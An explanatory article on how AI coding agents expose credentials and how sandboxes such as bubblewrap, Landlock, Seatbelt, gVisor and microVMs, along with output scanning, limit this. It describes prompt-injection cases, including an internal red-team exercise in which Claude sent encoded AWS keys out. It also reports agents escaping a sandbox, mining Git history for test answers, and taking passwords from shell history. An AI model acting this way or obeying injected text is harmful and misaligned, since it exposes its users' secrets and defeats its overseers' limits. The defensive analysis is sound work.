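# Sandboxing the processes AI models start, and scanning their output for leaked credentials

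## How does a credential get from a computer into an AI model's output?

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Software developers use agents to write and fix code, often on the same computers they work on themselves. Those computers hold credentials, or secrets, which are strings that grant access to whoever has them, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens and private keys. A stolen copy works until the owner rotates the credential, which means replacing it and cancelling the old one.

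An agent can leak a credential without anyone breaking in, because agents read and write text, and credentials are text. If a command prints a password, the password becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply, and it may appear in a code change, a bug report or a message to a stranger. To help prevent this, sandboxing restricts what the programs an agent starts can reach, and output scanning searches the agent's output for credentials before anyone else receives it.

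### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool. One of the tools takes a shell command, starts a new process (a running program) on the machine and returns whatever that process prints. Codex adds the printed text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer.

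The text a model can see is its context, which only grows through most of a session. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, tool inputs and outputs accumulate alongside the conversation and nothing resets between turns. A line that a command printed in the second minute is therefore still there an hour later, when the model writes its summary of the work, unless the program has replaced older material with a summary to save space. This is called compaction, and the summary it produces may repeat the line.

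Unless the model runs locally, the program sends the context over the network to the company that hosts the model, so a credential leaves the computer soon after a command prints it, well before anyone publishes anything. Claude Code also writes session transcripts to disk so that users can resume their work, which leaves more copies on the computer. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's intermediate messages may contain sensitive data even when the user never sees those messages.

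### Kinds of credential and where they sit

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials found in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, into nine kinds. API keys identify a customer to an online service. OAuth tokens give a program limited access to someone's account. Database credentials are often connection strings, single lines that contain the address, user name and password. The other kinds are plain passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, encryption keys, session tokens, the shared secrets that services use to verify automatic messages, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

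Whether a credential leaks often depends more on where it is stored than on what kind it is. Software has to start without a person typing in passwords, so it reads them from a few conventional places, where they are usually stored as plain text.

| Place | What it is | What it often holds |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Named values that a process receives when it starts | API keys, for example under the name `OPENAI_API_KEY` |
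| `.env` file | A text file in a project's folder, from which the project's software loads its variables | Database passwords, tokens for outside services |
| Key folders | Folders such as `~/.ssh` in the user's home directory | Private keys for logging in to other machines |
| Configuration files | Settings of particular programs, such as `~/.aws/credentials` | Access keys for cloud services |

The `.env` file exists partly to keep passwords out of source code. Developers list it in a file called `.gitignore` so that Git, the software that records a project's history, leaves it out of what they share. But as the security vendor Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* observes, an agent started in the folder can still read the file.

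### Why a spawned process can read them

A spawned process is any process that starts because the model asked for it, including those that other spawned processes start. It normally starts with its user's access. On Linux, a child process inherits copies of its parent's environment variables, according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, and of its parent's user and group identifiers, according to *credentials(7)* (where "credentials" means these identifiers, not secrets). The operating system uses these identifiers to decide whether a process may open a file. If a developer starts the agent program and the agent program starts a test, the test can open the developer's private keys just as the developer's text editor can. Chen and colleagues use the established term for this, ambient authority, meaning that the process may do everything its host may do, and nobody has to approve its use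 of any particular credential.

All of this was possible before agents, but it caused less worry when a person chose each command. With an agent, a model chooses the commands, partly on the basis of text that strangers wrote. *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, by the security company Imperva, describes how customers who reach Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, can store their Amazon cloud keys in Claude Code's settings. Claude Code loads the keys as environment variables, and every command it runs receives them. The customer supplied the keys to pay for model calls, but they also authorise anything else their account permits. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains how the company secures its own agent workflows, describes a similar default on the machines that run automated jobs for GitHub projects, where tokens are stored in environment variables and configuration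 files that every process can read.

Agent makers can limit which environment variables a launched process inherits. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* for Codex includes a setting for this, and the user can start from none. But this deals with only one row of the table, because the `.env` file stays on the disk and a project's own software will still load it.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose that a developer keeps the code of a small online shop in a repository, a project folder whose history Git records, with a shared copy on GitHub. The `.env` file contains two lines:

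```
DATABASE_URL=postgres://shop:heron-42-quarry@db.example.com/orders
GITHUB_TOKEN=ghp_…
```

The first is a connection string that contains the database password `heron-42-quarry`. The second is a token (shortened here) that lets anyone who has it change the shop's code on GitHub. Git ignores the file, so neither value has ever left the developer's machine. One of the shop's tests has started failing, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it and open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read and discuss on GitHub before they accept it.

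1. The model asks for the command that runs the test. The agent program starts it as a process, which inherits the developer's access.
2. The test loads `.env`, as it does on every run. It needs the password to reach the database.
3. The connection fails, because a settings file allows it too little time. The code that handles failures prints an error message, and the message includes the whole connection string.
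4. The agent program collects the printed text and adds it to the context. The next request carries the password to the company that hosts the model.
5. The model finds the time limit, raises it and asks for the test again. The test passes.
6. The model writes the pull request. Reviewers like to see what was broken, so the description quotes the original error message, password included, and the agent program posts it with the GitHub token.

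Anyone with access to the repository can now read the password, and if the repository is public, that means everyone. Editing the description afterwards does not delete existing copies, so the developer has to rotate the password. The token did not enter the model's context, even though the agent used it to publish. If the model had read the `.env` file directly, both the password and the token would have entered its context.

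Every component in this example worked as designed. The one questionable decision was to print the full connection string, a habit from when only the developer read the error messages. Chen and colleagues found the same fault in a real skill, *google-workspace*, whose code printed two OAuth tokens to its output. The agent added this output to its context, and a person could then get the tokens by asking to see them. Such debug printing was the most common fault in their sample. Printed text reaches the context the same way whether it comes from a skill or a repository.

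The pull request is only the most visible copy of the credential. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who work for a company with its own credential vault, describe exposure as a chain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. A secret enters the system, which copies it into conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports. Later something triggers its disclosure or misuse, and the damage depends on what the credential permits and how long it stays valid. Several of those copies exist by the time the shop's test passes. If nobody notices, `heron-42-quarry` may still open the database a year later.

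### Accident, prompt injection and the unapproved route

The shop's password leaked by accident, since nobody wanted it and no instruction called for it. A credential can also leak by accident without being printed. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample wrote a private key in plain text to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine could read.

An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately through prompt injection, which is text containing instructions that the model follows even though the text has no authority to give them. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. An attacker could file a bug report against the shop's repository saying that every fix must include a full list of environment variables. If the agent reads the report for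 background and complies, the attacker can read the list in the pull request. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the text arrives in material that the agent consults. In direct injection, the text arrives in the user's own message.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a direct case from February 2026, when a researcher in an internal exercise persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The case does not fit the definition perfectly, because the employee was entitled to instruct the agent and only the hidden author of the text was not. For the same reason, defences inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. The weakness is not limited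 to one product, since every model tested in *CredLeakBench* (2026) gave credentials to some recipients who had no right to them.

An attacker can also bypass the model. Chen and colleagues describe a skill that advertised weather forecasts, but when the agent ran it, its code read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker.

The third cause is an agent working around an obstacle in a way that nobody approved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid. In the shop example, suppose the developer has denied the agent access to `.env`, so the test cannot get its password. The model finds the connection string in the saved history of the developer's shell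 commands and writes it into the test file. The test then passes, but the code change contains the password.

The cause of a leak affects the form the credential takes. An accident usually leaves it intact and readable. An attacker can ask for a disguised version, as the February prompt did by requesting an encoded one. An agent on an unapproved route may use a credential without printing it. The harm then comes from what the agent did with the access, and there may be no leaked string to find.

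A sandbox restricts, from outside, the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach. In the shop, it acts while the test command runs, and it can block access to the key folders or refuse a connection to an attacker's server. An output scan searches text for strings that are, or look like, credentials. It runs at the release point, just before the pull request goes to GitHub. Neither one keeps the password in the error message from reaching the model's host, because the sandbox has to let the test read the password and the scan starts only after the host has received the message.

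## How often do AI tools expose credentials, and by which routes?

The shop's password ended up in a pull request, one of the few places where an outside researcher could have found it. The contexts of running agents are private, so most researchers count credentials that developers have already published, mainly on GitHub. Others run the tools in a test environment with fake credentials and track where they end up.

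### Credentials in public code

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing leaked credentials, scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it found 28,649,024 new credentials in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew by 43%, to about 1.94 billion. The credential total reached a record because there were more commits, even though the average commit contained slightly fewer credentials than a year earlier.

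Commits made with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. These figures are probably the number of credentials leaked per hundred commits, not the percentage of commits that leaked one. Dividing the year's leaked credentials by the year's public commits gives almost exactly 1.5%, and GitGuardian charts the comparison as secrets per 1,000 commits. If so, one commit with ten keys counts as much as ten commits with one key each, so the share of Claude Code commits that leak anything is probably below 3.2%.

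GitGuardian describes the commits as "co-authored" with Claude Code. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the commit messages it writes. GitGuardian probably searched for that line, though it doesn't explain its method in its summary of the report. Developers can turn the line off or commit the agent's code themselves. Commits without the line would count only towards the 1.5%, which covers all public commits.

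The 3.2% is also a yearly average, and the gap changed during that year. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that the rates for Claude Code and for human developers began to converge around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model may have leaked less, but the number of AI-assisted commits was climbing steeply at the same time, so the mix of users and projects probably changed too. Either way, the yearly average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

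GitGuardian's comparison is even weaker evidence that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because it compared the tool's users with everybody, not with similar developers doing similar work without the tool. Those users may be newer to programming; 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that inexperienced developers may ignore a model's warnings or tell it to include sensitive information. Users of coding agents may also build more software that needs keys to outside services. And a person still decides what to accept and publish, as GitGuardian itself stresses. Retellings often omit this caution. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) states that the tools doubled the leak rate "compared to human developers".

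GitGuardian sells to companies that worry about leaked credentials, so it has a reason to publicise large numbers, and the accuracy of all its counts depends on how often its scanner is wrong. These concerns apply less to its most troubling figure, which comes from testing whether credentials work. Of the credentials GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

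### Configuration files and saved approvals

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools), in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Developers often put these credentials in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It attributes much of this exposure to setup guides, which often tell readers to paste the key into the file.

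Developers also write keys into the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. *The New .env*, by the security vendor Radware, reports that Google API keys are the most common type there. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so the developer had apparently written it down only for the agent.

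With both kinds of file, a person typed the credential in. Claude Code can also write one to disk by itself. When it asks for permission to run a shell command and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command, character for character, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the model had queried the shop's orders with a command that included the connection string, and the developer had approved it this way, the settings file would now contain `heron-42-quarry`. A `.gitignore` that lists only `.env` would not keep the settings file out of the shared repository.

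Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, summarises a search for such files by Apiiro, another security company. In the first three days of November 2026, Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub. About 1.1% (1,122 files) contained real credentials. Apiiro counted 1,379 different credentials in these files, more than a third of which gave direct access to a database. It accepted a string as real if it was either a key in a known provider's format or a password next to a public address, and an AI reviewer agreed. Apiiro did not test the credentials, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key was live. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that Apiiro found another 1,160 credentials in Git history, shared settings files and chat transcripts that developers had stored in their repositories.

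The risk grows with use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten approval files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real credential, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, and of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command in the project by default. The leak therefore results from how the program stores approvals, so a better model would not necessarily fix it.

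GitGuardian's own count of the same leak is much higher. According to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the credentials worked at the time. Apiiro's narrow definition of a real credential may explain part of the difference. In 263 of the repositories, about one in ninety, the agent or its GitHub automation made the commit itself. In nearly all the others, a person presumably published the file, often without knowing what was in it. A security professional who writes on the site ironPeak describes doing this and later finding database passwords and API keys in the project's Git history.

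Credentials leak through public package registries as well as GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 46,500 published software packages. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 of those copies contained live credentials. InternetUA reports that users had complained about the saved commands since August 2025 and that many of the complaints led to no fix. It also reports that the head of Claude Code's development now says his team is considering a built-in credential scan and changes to the permission system.

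### Printed output in agent skills

Counts of public files miss leaks that stay inside a session. The best evidence on those leaks is the study of agent skills by Chen and colleagues, cited earlier. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from all 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They then used a keyword search and an analysis of the code and instructions to narrow the sample to 3,156 skills that seemed to handle credentials in a risky way.

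The researchers then ran each of the 3,156 skills in its own sandbox, with Claude Code as the agent. They supplied fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that they could recognise it wherever it appeared. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material that contained an injected instruction, such as a web page that asked for the API key. The researchers kept a skill for review if signs of a leak appeared in at least two of the ordinary runs or in any of the runs with an injection. This left 1,427 skills. Many of them had only sent a credential where it was supposed to go, so three reviewers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills and classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

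The 520 bad skills make up 3.1% of the sample. The careless ones fall into four groups, which overlap because a skill can have several faults:

| Fault | How the credential gets out | Share of the 437 vulnerable skills |
|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | The skill prints it, usually in debugging messages | 80.5% (352 skills) |
| Hardcoded credentials | The author left it in the published code or documentation | 24.5% (107) |
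| Insecure storage | The skill passes it in a command line or web address, where other programs can see it | 17.6% (77) |
| Artifact leakage | It stays behind in shell history, temporary files or caches | 1.1% (5) |

The printed-output fault appeared in 80.5% of the vulnerable skills, or about one in fifty of all skills sampled. These figures are not weighted by popularity, so a skill with no users counts as much as one that thousands have installed.

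How often skills leak without an attacker's help is less clear. Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 237 reached the researchers' threshold only when the material contained an injected instruction. Including the malicious skills, 283 of the 520 reached it in ordinary runs. Yet Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown. The 3.1% figure could be too low, because the researchers ran only skills with a tell-tale keyword in the sandbox and stopped each run after two minutes. It also may not hold for other marketplaces, which they did not sample.

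The researchers found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages behind 72% of the cases with hardcoded credentials, and concluded that coding tools may be spreading bad habits. This is hard to interpret without the same figure for skills that contain no credentials. If AI helped write 72% of all skills, the finding would not link AI assistance to hardcoded credentials. The evidence on repair is firmer. After the researchers reported the problem, skill authors removed credentials from their repositories, but the same strings remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies made by other people.

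### Reading the whole environment

An agent can expose far more than the shop's one password if it lists every environment variable or prints a whole configuration file. Udinmwen (2026) describes such a case in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (TechRadar magazine). A coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files. The exposed credentials included passwords for production systems (those in actual use) and tokens for a personnel system.

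No attacker was involved. One short command prints all the variables, and a human developer looking for a missing setting might well type it. The variables' names would often be enough, but the common command also prints their values. The article is a second-hand account, and its tags include the security company NordLayer and something called NordLayer AI Scout, so the story may have come from a vendor promoting a product. The story illustrates the route but doesn't show how common it is.

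Microsoft (2026) examined the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub, where it responds to bug reports and proposed changes that strangers may have written. The program could remove credentials from the environment of the shell commands it started, but its separate tool for reading files lacked this protection. Microsoft's researchers got that tool to open `/proc/self/environ`, a special file through which Linux shows a process its own environment variables, and obtained the API key used to bill for the model. This shows that the route was open, but it is unknown whether attackers used it.

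The damage from one such command depends on what the machine holds. In late 2025, a self-spreading attack called Shai-Hulud 2 stole credentials from developers' machines and posted them on GitHub. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different credentials, and 44% of the machines held more than ten. Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and test software automatically, which is also where Microsoft found its open route. Attackers have also used agents to search for credentials. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which altered versions of Nx, a popular package for building software, did this with whatever AI command-line tools the victim had installed. The attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

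### Credentials memorised in training

A model can also produce a credential that was never on the user's computer. Language models are trained on public code and sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. If one of those parts includes somebody's API key, the model may suggest that key when completing someone else's code. According to Endor Labs, a security vendor, models also learned from this code to tend to write credentials directly into programs, and many models reuse the same invented placeholders across applications.

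The figures in circulation are old. Audience Intelligence's *Report #004* repeats the best-known ones, that researchers extracted 2,702 hardcoded credentials from the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, and that 200 of these were real. The newsletter does not name the study, but the numbers match a 2023 experiment in which researchers deleted credentials from public code and had Copilot fill the gaps. Because they were trying to extract credentials, the result shows that Copilot had memorised some, but not how often it exposes them in ordinary use. The model tested is also several generations old.

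The newer counts cannot be used to tell whether current models still output memorised credentials, because a key found in fresh code looks the same whether it came from the training data, the developer's `.env` file or the developer's clipboard. A memorised credential had already leaked before the model's maker collected it, but the model may now expose it to people who would never have searched for it. A sandbox cannot prevent this because the credential is already in the model.

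### Ranking the routes

Published files expose the most credentials that strangers can demonstrably obtain. Source code, MCP configurations and saved approvals account for nearly all the confirmed exposures, and in most of them a person took the last step that made the credential public. Judging by the skills study, printed output is probably the most common way for a credential to enter an agent's context, but the study did not track where the credentials went next. Many may have gone no further than the model's host.

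Theft by a malicious skill is rarer, at about one skill in 200 in Chen and colleagues' sample, but it may do more harm per case because the credential goes directly to someone who wants to use it. Prompt injection is harder to rank because tests don't measure how often attackers try it. It works well in tests, and the 237 skills that failed only under injection suggest that many tools are vulnerable to it. Memorised credentials rank last for now, based on old and limited evidence.

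None of these studies measures the share of ordinary sessions in which a working credential enters the context, or the share in which it then reaches an outsider. The companies that host the models are in the best position to count, because they receive those contexts. The studies also lack a matched comparison of developers with and without an agent. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, drew on 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found little agreement on how to evaluate its security.

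Most of the exposure may be in private code. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal company repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began outside repositories, in tools such as the chat service Slack. Its published figures do not count incidents involving an agent separately.

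## How does a sandbox confine the processes a model starts?

The shop's test needed one database password, but it could also open the developer's login keys and cloud keys. A sandbox removes access that a task doesn't need. The operating system enforces these limits while a process runs, so they apply to whatever command the model chooses.

Agent programs can also try to block dangerous commands by comparing the text of each command with a list of forbidden ones before it runs. This works badly because a shell accepts many spellings of the same command and one program can start another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment called ShellSieve, in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 such lists from public GitHub projects. Depending on the kind of trick, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed. In Apache Magpie's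 *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project whose agents handle confidential security reports, these lists serve only to catch careless attempts. A sandbox doesn't have to recognise the command, because it can stop every process from opening the key folder, whichever program tries.

### Namespaces, Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest sandboxes change how the kernel handles one process's system calls. As Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, that process passes the limits on to every process it starts, so a test runner can't escape them by launching another program.

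On Linux, the kernel can give a process its own namespaces, which are private versions of resources that processes normally share. A mount namespace is a private arrangement of files and folders, a PID namespace is a private list of running processes, and a network namespace is a private set of network connections. Bubblewrap, a small program that both Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, builds sandboxes from namespaces. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the sandbox starts with an empty file system, and whoever runs Bubblewrap adds what the process needs, mainly with bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear in the new file system as either read-only or writable. The process cannot see the rest of the machine's files.

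Bubblewrap needs no administrator rights and no second copy of the operating system. The process still uses the host's kernel, and a mounted folder is the real folder, so a file deleted there is deleted from the host. The main inconvenience is working out what to mount. Bubblewrap's maintainers stress, in the documentation that Debian distributes, that it is a tool for building sandboxes, not a finished sandbox. A careless configuration that mounts the whole home folder exposes all the keys in it.

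Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves the file system as it is and adds rules. A program lists the folders that it and the processes it starts may read or write, and the kernel blocks attempts to open files anywhere else. Newer versions can also restrict TCP connections, which carry most internet traffic, by port number. Ordinary users can set these rules, which barely slow programs down because the kernel applies them itself.

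Seccomp filters system calls by type. For example, it can forbid the call that one process uses to inspect another's memory. But the filter can read only the call's number and the plain numbers passed with it. A file name is stored elsewhere in the process's memory, so the filter can't distinguish `.env` from `README.md`. Developers therefore normally combine seccomp with another mechanism.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox designed for agents' commands. The kernel enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, makes decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it connects to. A well-known way to evade such a supervisor is to change the address in memory after the check and before the kernel uses it. Sandlock's supervisor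 therefore copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself from that copy. It refuses any operation it can't check safely.

Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock slows programs down on an ordinary workstation with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, which took about 6 in total. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container system. That is about a quarter of a second, which is noticeable when an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. Redis, a database program, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while in Docker it ran at about 76% of normal speed. Sending network traffic through the supervisor lengthened a small exchange from 20 microseconds to 55, but this hardly matters next to a call to a model, which takes at least a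 tenth of a second.

Their evidence on security is weaker. They ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock applied its rules correctly in all ten. But nobody was trying to break out of the sandbox, and Wang and Zheng don't consider attacks that exploit flaws in the kernel.

Apple's equivalent on macOS is Seatbelt. The agent program writes a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel checks each system call against it. As with Landlock, the files stay where they are. Seatbelt comes with macOS, but some tools fail under it. Anthropic lists several, including Git when it connects over SSH and command-line programs written in Go, which may be unable to verify secure connections.

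Windows had no suitable sandboxing tool, and OpenAI's first attempt there shows why enforcement has to come from outside the process. According to Wiesen, the prototype blocked the network mainly by setting environment variables that directed programs to a dead address, but programs could ignore those variables. The current version runs commands under separate Windows user accounts and uses firewall rules to block network access for the account used for offline work. This requires the user to grant administrator rights during setup.

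### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A container runs a program from an image, a packaged file system that contains the program and everything it needs. It confines the program with namespaces, a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time. Every run starts in the same clean environment, but somebody has to build and update the images. Containers also share the host's kernel, and a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for a process to get out (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*).

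gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles system calls on the container's behalf, so far fewer kinds of request reach the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some build tools don't work properly because gVisor doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs inside the claude.ai chat service.

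A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, enforces the boundary. A process that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, or something the user has connected, such as a shared folder, to reach the host. MicroVMs, such as Amazon's widely used Firecracker, are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. They need a computer with hardware support for virtualisation, and the developer's tools have to be installed inside them.

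The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rough.

| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What it shares with the host | Start-up time or main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap (namespaces) | Host kernel | Kernel and mounted folders | About 30 ms |
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | Host kernel and a supervisor | Kernel and the permitted files | About 6 ms |
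| Seatbelt | macOS kernel | Kernel and the permitted files | Some tools fail |
| Docker container | Host kernel | Kernel and mounted folders | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | A small part of the kernel, and mounted folders | About 200 ms, and slower system calls |
| Firecracker microVM | Hypervisor | Hardware and any connected folders | About 100 ms |

A minimal virtual machine can start faster than a Docker container, so stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. The ranking of isolation designs by strength is based mostly on reasoning about how much of the host's kernel a process can reach. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test these designs against one another on a shared benchmark. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) attempts a direct comparison of products based on virtual machines, containers, gVisor and microVMs.

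### The shop inside bubblewrap

Suppose the developer runs the shop's test on Linux through bubblewrap, with a command like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc /etc \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop \
      --chdir /home/dev/shop --unshare-pid \
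      npm test
```

The `--ro-bind` options mount folders read-only, and `--bind` mounts the project so that the test can write to it. The `--unshare-pid` option gives the test its own list of processes. The command doesn't restrict network access, because the test has to reach the database.

| Path | What the test finds there |
|---|---|
| `/usr` and `/etc` | The host's programs and system settings, read-only |
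| `/home/dev/shop` | The real project folder, writable, including `.env` |
| `/tmp` | An empty folder that disappears afterwards |
| `/proc` | Information about processes inside the sandbox only |
| `/home/dev/.ssh`, `/home/dev/.aws`, shell history, other projects | Nothing |

If the test, or anything it starts, tries to open the private key in `/home/dev/.ssh`, it gets the error "No such file or directory" rather than the usual "Permission denied", because the file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. Apache Magpie describes the same result for the Amazon keys under Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks the attempt with "Operation not permitted". The sandbox also blocks access to the developer's shell history, where the model found the connection string in one of the unapproved routes described earlier.

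The sandbox does not prevent the original leak. The `.env` file is inside the project folder, so the test still loads it and `heron-42-quarry` still enters the context. Hiding the rest of the home folder protects every credential except the two in the project.

A virtual machine doesn't hide credentials in the project folder if that folder is shared with it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a microVM. In its clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the repository and can't change the original. But Docker warns that the original remains readable inside the virtual machine, including files that Git ignores, such as `.env`.

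The developer could hide the file. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a rule for Codex that denies access to every file in the project whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and if that search has a depth limit, it can miss a file buried in subfolders. The rule also doesn't cover a file called `.env.local`. If the rule hides the file, the shop's test fails for lack of a password. The developer then has to supply a harmless password for a test database, or arrange for a component outside the sandbox to use the real one for the test.

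### Why clearing environment variables is not enough

Some developers load credentials into their shell's environment instead of leaving them in a file. Bubblewrap passes environment variables to the sandboxed process by default, so hiding files doesn't hide these credentials. Clearing the variables first seems to solve the problem.

Upsun, a hosting company, demonstrated the gap on its own service. It started a process with all but three environment variables removed, and listing the variables from inside that process showed only those three. But every process in the container ran as the same user, and Linux exposes information about running processes under `/proc`. The new process could read the other processes' variables there, including an API key, a GitHub token and database credentials. It could also read their memory, which may contain secrets that were never in a variable. These other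 processes usually include the program that runs the agent.

The process therefore needs a private process list as well as a clean environment. In the shop's command, `--unshare-pid` and `--proc` provide the private list, so the test finds no entries under `/proc` for processes outside the sandbox. Upsun used a user namespace, which runs the process as a different user, and a setting that hides other users' processes.

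Agents that already run inside a container may not get this protection in full. Many containers don't let bubblewrap create a fresh `/proc`, so Claude Code has a weaker mode that reuses the container's `/proc`. Anthropic warns that this mode exposes information about other processes and considerably weakens security. Upsun reported in April 2026 that the variables and memory of other processes remained unreadable in this mode, but their command lines were visible. A password typed into a command could therefore leak, which is one of the faults Chen and colleagues found in agent skills.

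Filtering variables by name also misses some credentials. Codex has an optional filter that removes variables whose names contain `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. In the shop, it would remove `GITHUB_TOKEN` but keep `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the password. Codex can also be set to pass on only a few basic variables, which would remove both. Upsun reports that neither Codex nor Claude Code's sandbox cleared the environment by default. Claude Code's users can list variables for the sandbox to remove, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list.

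### What current products leave outside

Besides running shell commands, agents have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and they may use local MCP servers or hooks, which are commands the agent program runs automatically at set moments. A product's sandbox may cover all of these or only some.

| Product | Boundary | Inside | Outside | Files readable by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt; off by default | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | Almost the whole computer |
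| Codex on the user's computer | Bubblewrap with seccomp, Seatbelt, or special Windows accounts; on by default | Shell commands and the processes they start, built-in file operations | MCP servers, app connectors, actions approved to run outside | Almost the whole computer |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | The whole agent and a separate Docker system | Local MCP servers connected through Docker's gateway | The project folder |
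| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Code that the agent runs | The agent loop, local MCP servers, the store of credentials | Folders the user selects, and Claude's settings folder |

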